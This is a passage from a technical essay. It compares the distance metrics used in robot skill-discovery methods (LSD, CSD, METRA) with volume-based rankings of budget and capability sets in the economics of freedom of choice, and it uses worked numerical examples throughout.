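which is large if φ moves a long way in the direction of z. Since z points in a different direction for each skill, the robot has to learn to move φ in many directions. But the program also adjusts φ to increase the reward, and without a limit it could simply multiply φ by a million. The methods therefore impose a constraint,

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y),

so that φ can move far only if the robot moves far according to d.

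*Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery* (LSD), the 2022 method, uses the Euclidean metric on the list of numbers that describes the state:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

*Controllability-aware skill discovery* (CSD) counts a change as longer if the robot rarely achieves it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, fit a normal distribution to the robot's recent steps. For each state s, it predicts the next state, with mean μ(s) and covariance matrix Σ(s). The constraint for a step from s to s′ is

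‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

Suppose a robot's gripper position typically varies by 5 centimetres per step and an object's position by 0.5 centimetres. Moving the gripper 1 centimetre further than predicted then counts as 1/25, or 0.04, while moving the object 1 centimetre further than predicted counts as 4. As the robot gets better at pushing the object, the object's position varies more, so pushing it counts for less.

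The right-hand side of this constraint can differ between the two directions, so it is not a true distance. Park and colleagues prove that any non-negative function works. The constraint then acts as if d were the length of the shortest chain of steps between two states, with each step measured in its shorter direction.

The third method, METRA, counts time. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, define the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps that the robot needs to get from one to the other. The constraint is

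‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

Checking single steps is enough, because if no step moves φ by more than 1, k steps cannot move it by more than k.

### Moving the arm or moving the object

The clearest test of the metric uses a simulated robot arm at a table with one object on it. Depending on the version, the arm has to push the object, slide it across a slippery surface or pick it up. Park and colleagues trained CSD, LSD, DIAYN and DADS for 80,000 episodes on each version, with eight runs per method. The state included the positions of both the gripper and the object. Under the Euclidean metric, moving the gripper 10 centimetres counts as much as moving the object 10 centimetres, and moving the gripper is easier. LSD, which uses this metric, learned to move the arm and ignored the object. DIAYN and DADS did the same. CSD learned to move the object in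 many directions in all three versions.

To check that the metric caused the difference, Park and colleagues trained a variant of CSD that differed only in using Euclidean distance. It did not learn to move objects. Neither did two versions of LSD that rescaled each coordinate by how much it usually varied. One possible reason is that CSD's weights, unlike a fixed rescaling, can vary from state to state.

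In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave, none of the methods had any information about the tasks. With 16 skills each, CSD completed 10 tasks on average, DIAYN 4, LSD 2 and DADS none. After about 4,000 episodes, CSD assigned a large distance to sliding a cabinet door. Once the robot had mastered the door, that distance fell, and the robot moved on to harder tasks.

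In the 2022 experiments, LSD had already moved objects with a similar arm, but the researchers had restricted the methods to the object's part of the state. This restriction is also a choice of metric, because it gives the arm's own movements a length of zero. With the same restriction in the later pick-up experiment, LSD learned to lift the object in three of eight runs, and CSD in all eight.

LSD's metric also requires a choice of units for each coordinate. In the walking experiments, Park and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random movement. Switching from metres to feet therefore makes no difference, but each coordinate's weight in the metric depends on how the robot happens to move at random. With LSD, a four-legged robot called Ant learned to walk in almost every direction. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the skills still depend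 on the shape of the reachable region in the rescaled coordinates.

### Learning from images

When the state is a camera image, Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how far a robot has moved. Suppose a black square 8 pixels wide moves across a white image, where black is 0 and white is 1. After it has moved 8 pixels, 64 pixels have turned white and 64 have turned black, so the Euclidean distance from the first image is √128, or about 11.3. After 40 pixels the distance is still 11.3, so a robot rewarded for increasing it would earn nothing for moving the square any further. If distance is instead measured in steps, at one pixel per step, it rises from 8 to 40.

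Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 other methods, mostly using eight runs. The state was a list of coordinates for Ant and a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, and a 64-by-64-pixel colour image for a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen. LSD learned to travel in Ant and HalfCheetah but did not learn to walk from images. METRA was the only method that learned to walk in different directions from images.

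This comparison isolates the metric less cleanly than the robot-arm test, because LSD also enforces its constraint with a different technique. The floor's colour also varied from place to place, so the robot could work out where it was from the images. On a plain floor, two places could produce the same image, and φ would have to treat them as the same state. Step counts are independent of labels only if different states have different labels.

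### What a step count depends on

Given such labels, the dynamics determine the step count. For example, the household from the section on linear systems needs one period to multiply its savings by e, whether it records them in dollars or as logarithms. Step counts also stay the same under symmetries of the dynamics. If a robot moves the same way after a quarter turn of its surroundings, the turn leaves all step counts unchanged. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) uses such symmetries in a method based on METRA.

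But someone has to choose the length of a time step. Making every step longer mostly divides all distances by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking, but rounding can make different distances equal. Movements that take 0.3 and 0.9 seconds both count as one step if a step lasts a second, but as 3 and 9 steps if it lasts a tenth of a second.

Step counts also depend on which actions the robot is allowed. Suppose a delivery robot needs 60 steps to reach the garden and 300 to reach the roof by the stairs. If it gains access to a lift, the roof may be only 20 steps away. The robot can do more than before, yet the farther of the two places is now the garden, at 60 steps instead of 300. Adding actions can only shorten distances, just as it can only enlarge reachable sets, so a large distance in steps is not a sign of power.

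Another difficulty is that getting from one state to another may take more steps than getting back. Knocking a vase off a table may take one step, while restoring it is impossible. The length of φ(x) − φ(y) is the same in both directions, so in METRA it cannot exceed the smaller of the two step counts. A whole vase and a broken one can then be at most one unit apart, and METRA gives no extra weight to the change being permanent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this could be too restrictive in environments with many such changes.

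Their suggested remedy is a *quasimetric*, a distance that need not be the same in both directions. The distance from a state to itself is still zero, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) describes several ways to build one, and *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) uses a neural network designed to satisfy the rule about detours. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) splits a learned distance into a symmetric part and a directional part. The directional part dominated in PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, but its pattern varied from task to task.

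Like empowerment, a step count ignores how important a change is. Emptying a city's water tank may take one step, while crossing an empty field may take 200. Several later methods get information about importance from people, directly or indirectly. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) has a language model describe each state and treats states as far apart if their descriptions differ in meaning. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people label which kinds of behaviour are relevant. *COLLIE* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoDont, that uses a classifier's output as its distance.

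In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), robots learned skills by playing games against copies of themselves. An AI model described videos of the skills, and the diversity score was the average distance between the descriptions. The new method scored about twice as high as the best baseline on Ant and a humanoid, and 28 percent higher on a robot arm, averaged over three runs. METRA was among the baselines, but it maximizes distance in a different metric from the one used for this score.

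### Was it the metric?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, question whether the step-count metric explains METRA's success. They note that METRA's training procedure enforces the constraint only on average, over the steps the robot has taken. In 10,000 steps sampled from Ant's training, the average squared change in φ was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied widely around it. A rare step can therefore count as several steps. If one step in 100 has a squared length of 50 and the others have about 0.5, the average is still about 1, but the rare step is about 7 units long. Distance in METRA thus depends partly on how often the robot takes each kind of step.

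Zheng and colleagues then replaced the constraint with a term derived from mutual information, and Ant covered as much ground as before. Their simplified method, CSF, roughly matched METRA across six environments, with ten runs each. But it failed when they rewarded the robot for the whole mutual-information objective, which includes a term that penalizes movement of φ in the directions of other skills. The form of the reward therefore seems to matter a lot, and METRA's results are weaker evidence about the metric than the robot-arm test. Distance may still matter, because CSF learns from pairs of successive states and rewards the robot for moving φ from one to the next.

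What a robot learns also depends on which variables its state includes. If a walking robot's state leaves out its location, the robot returns to the same state after each stride. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that METRA's reward for such repetitive movement collapses to zero. Adding location or elapsed time to the state avoids the collapse, but the added variable then dominates what the robot learns. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tested METRA on a complex humanoid and recorded a success rate of zero. It concludes that METRA fails on such a robot without extra data or a restricted set of variables.

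*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that METRA's preference for distance favours moving as fast as possible, which may be undesirable on a physical robot. The paper's method lets the user split the state into parts and choose how the robot should explore each one. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) rewards movements that repeat at different rates, and finds that this can be combined with METRA to vary both where a robot goes and the rhythm of its movement.

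### Distance travelled and reachable volume

The robot-arm test shows that changing the metric can change what an agent does, even with the same body and surroundings, but it doesn't show that reachable volume would have changed. CSD's program rescales the estimated variances so that their product is 1 at every state. If we use the inverse of the resulting matrix as the metric G, its determinant is also 1, and every set has the same volume as under the Euclidean metric. A score based on volume would then be unable to distinguish the two metrics, even though one led the arm to wave about and the other led it to push an object.

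METRA's objective also differs from volume. Park and colleagues analyse a simplified case with a squared reward and a linear φ, in which step counts equal straight-line distances in some space and the reachable states fill an ellipsoid there. The best achievable value is then the sum of the squares of the ellipsoid's longest half-axes, one for each number in z. If z has two numbers, an ellipse with half-axes of 30 and 5 steps scores 925, and a disc with a radius of 14 steps scores 392. But the disc has the larger area, 616 compared with 471, so volume ranks the two shapes in the opposite order.

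An agent's own step count also can't show how powerful it is. In 10 steps, a snail and a car can each get at most 10 of their own steps away, so the difference between them disappears, as it does when an ellipsoid is measured by its own metric. Comparing two agents requires a common metric, but if we use one agent's step count for both, the result can depend on which agent we choose. Suppose drone A flies at 2 metres per second horizontally and 1 metre per second vertically, while drone B flies at 1 metre per second horizontally and 2 metres per second vertically. In 10 seconds, B can climb 20 metres, which would take A 20 seconds, so B gets twice as far as A when distance is measured by A's travel times. If we use B's travel times instead, A gets twice as far as B.

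The experiments do report one quantity that resembles a reachable volume. To compare methods on Ant, the researchers divide the floor into 1-unit squares and count how many the robot visits. This count is roughly an area in ordinary floor coordinates, and it ignores the rest of Ant's 29-dimensional state, such as its leg angles. It also measures where the trained robot goes, which may be much less than where it could go. Similarly, the robot arm trained with LSD could have reached every state that the arm trained with CSD reached, including those in which the object had moved.

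## Budget sets and freedom of choice measured by volume

Shoppers, like trained robots, may use only a small part of what is within their reach. Economists who study freedom of choice therefore look at everything a person could buy, not just at what the person does buy. The *budget set* contains all bundles of goods that cost no more than the person's income. If p lists the prices, x the amounts bought and m the income, it contains every x without negative entries for which

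p · x ≤ m.

Tadenuma and Xu (2010), in *The Walrasian Distribution of Opportunity Sets*, follow the economist Amartya Sen in holding that the set of opportunities available to a person reflects their freedom of choice. In a market, this is the budget set. If a central planner instead assigns each person one particular bundle, no one has any choice.

A budget set resembles a reachable set, with income and prices in place of controls and a horizon. But whether a person can obtain a bundle in their budget set may depend on what others choose. Tadenuma and Xu imagine two people who each own 5 units of bread and 3 of meat, with both goods priced at 1. Either person can afford 7 units of bread, but if one takes 7, the other can't have 6, because there are only 10 in total.

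With two goods, the budget set is a triangle. If a and b are the largest affordable amounts of each good, its area is ab/2. With n goods, the volume is the product of the largest affordable amounts of each good, divided by n! (1 × 2 × … × n). Suppose budget A can buy at most 12 loaves of bread or 12 litres of milk, and budget B at most 40 loaves or 4 litres. The areas are 72 and 80, so B ranks higher. Neither set contains the other, since only A allows 12 litres of milk and only B allows 40 loaves.

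### Three axioms that lead to volume

Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, derives the ranking by volume from three axioms:

- *Symmetry*: exchanging the roles of two goods does not change a budget set's rank. A budget for 40 loaves or 4 litres offers as much freedom as one for 4 loaves or 40 litres.
- *Monotonicity*: a budget set that contains another, and more besides, offers more freedom.
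- *Invariance of scaling effects*: if we multiply all amounts of a good by the same positive number in every budget set, the ranking stays the same. Measuring milk in pints instead of litres is one example.

We can see why these conditions lead to volume by comparing A with a third budget, which can buy at most 36 loaves or 4 litres and also has an area of 72. If we measure milk in thirds of a litre, A's largest amounts become 12 and 36, and the third budget's become 36 and 12. The two sets are now mirror images, so they tie by symmetry. By scaling invariance, changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking, so they also tie in litres. B contains the third budget and more, so by monotonicity it ranks above the third budget and therefore above A.

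The same steps work for any two budgets. If their areas are equal, some change of units turns them into mirror images. With more than two goods, we can adjust two goods at a time, keeping the product of their largest affordable amounts fixed.

Symmetry means that halving the price of paper clips adds as much freedom as halving the price of food, because the volume is a product and either change doubles it. Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, considers "one and a half" of Xu's axioms open to dispute and proposes a different measure, the distance from the origin to the budget line along a chosen ray. This amounts to counting how many copies of a chosen reference basket a person can afford. If the basket holds one loaf and one litre, A can buy 6 baskets and B about 3.6. If it holds ten loaves and one litre, A can buy about 1.1 and B can buy 2. Relabelling the amounts doesn't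 affect these numbers, because the basket stays the same, but someone has to choose the basket.

### Recording the same amounts differently

Xu's third axiom covers changes of unit but not nonlinear changes of coordinates. If we record each amount x as ln(1 + x), the first loaf counts for more than the fortieth. (Plain ln x would give infinite areas, because the logarithm falls without limit near zero.) By the change-of-variables rule, a bundle of x loaves and y litres has weight 1/((1 + x)(1 + y)), and the areas become 5.47 for A and 4.99 for B. This reverses the ranking, although what each person can buy has not changed.

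B was originally only slightly larger than A. The part of B outside A has an area of 43.6, and the part of A outside B has an area of 35.6, so B is certain to remain larger only if no bundle is weighted more than about 1.22 times as heavily as another.

Someone who accepts scaling invariance can object to the logarithm. If we count loaves and litres in hundreds before taking ln(1 + x), the areas become 0.0067 and 0.0070, and B again has the larger area. The 1 in the formula is an implicit reference amount, much as the drone's safety coefficient contained an implicit reference volume. Writing ln(1 + x/x₀) and giving x₀ a unit can answer the objection, but then the choice of x₀ needs a justification.

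Recording every amount as the same positive power of x never reverses a ranking of linear budget sets. Let the new coordinates be xᵏ and yᵏ. The new area is the integral of k²xᵏ⁻¹yᵏ⁻¹ over the triangle x/a + y/b ≤ 1. Substituting x = as and y = bt turns this into

(ab)ᵏ × ∫∫ over s + t ≤ 1 of k²sᵏ⁻¹tᵏ⁻¹ ds dt.

The integral no longer contains a or b, so the area depends only on their product, and a larger product always gives a larger area. The same argument works for more goods. But if the goods have different powers, the area depends on a and b separately, and the ranking can reverse.

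| How the amounts are recorded | Area of A | Area of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72 | 80 |
| Squares | 3,456 | 4,267 |
| Square roots | 9.42 | 9.93 |
| Square root for bread, milk unchanged | 27.7 | 16.9 |
| ln(1 + x) for both | 5.47 | 4.99 |

The measure in the fourth row satisfies monotonicity and scaling invariance. It violates only symmetry, since it gives the price of milk more influence than the price of bread.

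### Rations and other irregular budgets

Many real budgets don't have a straight edge. Suppose the government limits purchases of bread to 24 loaves. This leaves A unchanged but cuts B's area from 80 to 67.2, which is below A's 72. If we record both amounts as squares, the areas are 3,456 for A and 3,502 for the rationed B, so B still ranks higher. Recording amounts as powers can therefore change the ranking once the budget sets are no longer linear. Area computed from squares also satisfies all three of Xu's axioms on rationed budgets, so the axioms no longer single out volume on this larger class of sets.

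*On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments* (Vannucci and Savaglio, 2009) characterizes the ranking by volume for all finite unions of convex, compact sets. These include most of the sets economists study, such as budgets with rations or bulk discounts and sets that arise from production. The characterization relies on a theorem by Daniel Klain and Gian-Carlo Rota about *valuations*. A valuation assigns sizes to sets so that the size of two sets together is the sum of their sizes minus the size of their overlap. In the usual version of the theorem, ordinary volume is, up to a constant factor, the only continuous valuation that gives flat sets size zero and stays the same when a set shifts or rotates.

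Vannucci and Savaglio conclude that ranking freedom by volume is justified only under "quite unusual conditions", and suggest that this may be why welfare economists have ignored it. The conditions in the geometric theorem are hard to defend for goods. Invariance under shifts suited the drone's positions, but for a shopper it would mean that being able to choose anywhere from 0 to 1 loaves offers as much freedom as being able to choose anywhere from 30 to 31. Rotations would mix loaves with litres, and their effect would depend on the units.

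Budget sets can also be flat. If a shop stops selling milk, the budget set for bread and milk has zero area, however much bread the person can afford. Miyagishima (2012), in *Ranking linear budget sets with different available goods*, studies such budget sets and characterizes two ranking rules, using axioms from both preference-based and preference-independent views of freedom.

### Goods or functionings

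Sen argues that goods matter because of what people can do and be with them. He calls these *functionings*, such as being well nourished, being warm and getting around. A person's *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings the person can achieve. Farina, Peluso and Savaglio (2003), in *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings*, use a linear model in which each unit of a good produces fixed amounts of the functionings. These amounts differ between types of people, so two people with the same income and prices can have different capability sets.

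Suppose two people can each buy at most 12 units of food or 12 units of heating fuel. The first gets one unit of nourishment from each unit of food and one unit of warmth from each unit of fuel. The second lives in a draughty flat and gets only half as much warmth from the same fuel. Their budget sets both have an area of 72, but their capability sets have areas of 72 and 36. If the second person's income rises by a third, their budget area becomes 128 and their capability area becomes 64. The second person then has more freedom than the first measured in goods, but less measured in functionings. Scaling invariance does not rule this out, because it applies only when both people's amounts are multiplied by the same factor, and here the factors for warmth differ.

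Farina and colleagues find signs of such differences in European household data. Among Italians in the bottom two fifths of the income distribution, a higher percentage of those in the South than in the North had both the worst health and the lowest education. This suggests that income alone does not determine what people can achieve, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

For one person, functionings can be a nonlinear relabelling of goods. If nourishment grows as ln(1 + x) with the amount x of bread, and another functioning grows the same way with milk, then 5.47 and 4.99 are areas in the space of functionings. Budget B then offers more freedom when area is measured in goods, but A offers more when it is measured in functionings.

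Goods and functionings may also differ in number, and then neither is a relabelling of the other. If we divide milk into whole and skimmed, at the same price, there are three goods, and the volumes are 12 × 12 × 12/6 = 288 for A and 40 × 4 × 4/6 = 107 for B. If we divide bread into white and brown instead, the volumes are 288 for A and 1,067 for B. So the ranking depends on how finely the shop classifies its products. Functionings avoid this problem, because two kinds of milk that nourish equally well do not add a dimension. But whoever lists the functionings still has to decide whether to count physical and mental health as one item or two.

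Farina and colleagues rank capability sets not by volume but by their Euclidean distance from a target, such as an average level of each functioning or a poverty line. Suppose the target is (10, 10), one person can achieve anything up to (10, 4), and another anything up to (5, 10). The distances are 6 and 5, so the second person is closer. If we halve the unit of the first functioning, the distances become 6 and 10, and the first person is closer. This change of units would not affect a ranking by volume.

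### Value, variety and preferences

Volume does not measure how good the options are or how much they differ in kind. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, raise both concerns about counting options. Ten ways of walking to work are more options than one way of walking and one of cycling, but arguably offer less variety. A long list of poor options may be worth less than a short list of good ones. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs consider volume an improvement on counting but object to Xu's symmetry axiom, because people may care more about one functioning than another.

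One reply is that a measure of freedom should not depend on what a person wants. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the usual economic method, a set of options is worth as much as its best element, so Jill would be equally well off if civil engineering were the only career available. If freedom matters in itself, a measure of it must also give some value to the careers she turns down.

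But without preferences, Foster explains, finite lists of options can be ranked only by set inclusion, which leaves most pairs unranked, or by adding axioms that lead to counting. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu derived the counting rule from three axioms, but Foster finds the rule profoundly arbitrary. Axioms alone don't determine a single measure in a continuum either. In *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu show that different sets of plausible axioms lead to different kinds of numerical ranking.

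Volume is also not fully neutral about preferences. It ranks linear budget sets in the same order as a consumer who values a bundle by the product of its two amounts. This consumer spends half of any income on each good. If the whole income would buy a of one good or b of the other, the consumer buys a/2 and b/2, and the bundle's value is ab/4, half the area of the budget set. The rankings also match for any number of goods when the consumer divides spending equally among them.

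The two rankings disagree under rationing. This consumer would spend budget B on 20 loaves and 2 litres, so a limit of 24 loaves doesn't change that choice, and B stays ahead of A by 40 to 36. But the limit does remove options, and ranking by volume therefore puts A first. A defender of volume can fairly say that a measure of freedom should count those lost options, since a ration takes away choices even from people who wouldn't have made them.

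Fayard and colleagues propose a compromise between counting every combination and counting only the best. Their measure integrates a weight φ(v) over all combinations that the person can achieve or that are no better in any respect than an achievable one. The variable v is the value the person places on a combination, and φ determines how strongly valuable combinations count. With φ = 1, the measure is plain volume.

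The illustration uses three sets, called P, Q and R here, and defines v as the sum of two functionings. P has one option, (10, 3). Q has eight options, from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a sum of 9. R has two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Weight φ(v) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain volume) | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |

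Each set ranks first under at least one weight. The weight φ acts as a density, and Fayard and colleagues leave how to determine a person's φ to later work.

Even when φ and v are known, the measure depends on coordinates, because it integrates over ordinary volume. How much a person values each combination doesn't determine how much volume the combinations around it should take up. The measure satisfies scaling invariance, since a change of units multiplies every score by the same number. But if we record the first functioning as its square and let each combination keep its old value v, then with φ(v) = v the scores become 2,450 for P, 1,302 for Q and 906 for R, which reverses the whole order.

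Foster also discusses an approach that needs no volume. It considers several preferences a person might turn out to have, and ranks one set above another only if all of them agree. If a person might want only bread or only milk, A and B remain unranked. The more preferences we allow, the fewer pairs we can rank, and if we allow every possible preference, we can rank one set above another only if it contains the other. Foster describes an extension by the economist Kenneth Arrow that ranks every pair by assigning probabilities to the preferences and averaging the best achievable utilities. The result depends on those probabilities and on how the utilities are scaled against one another.
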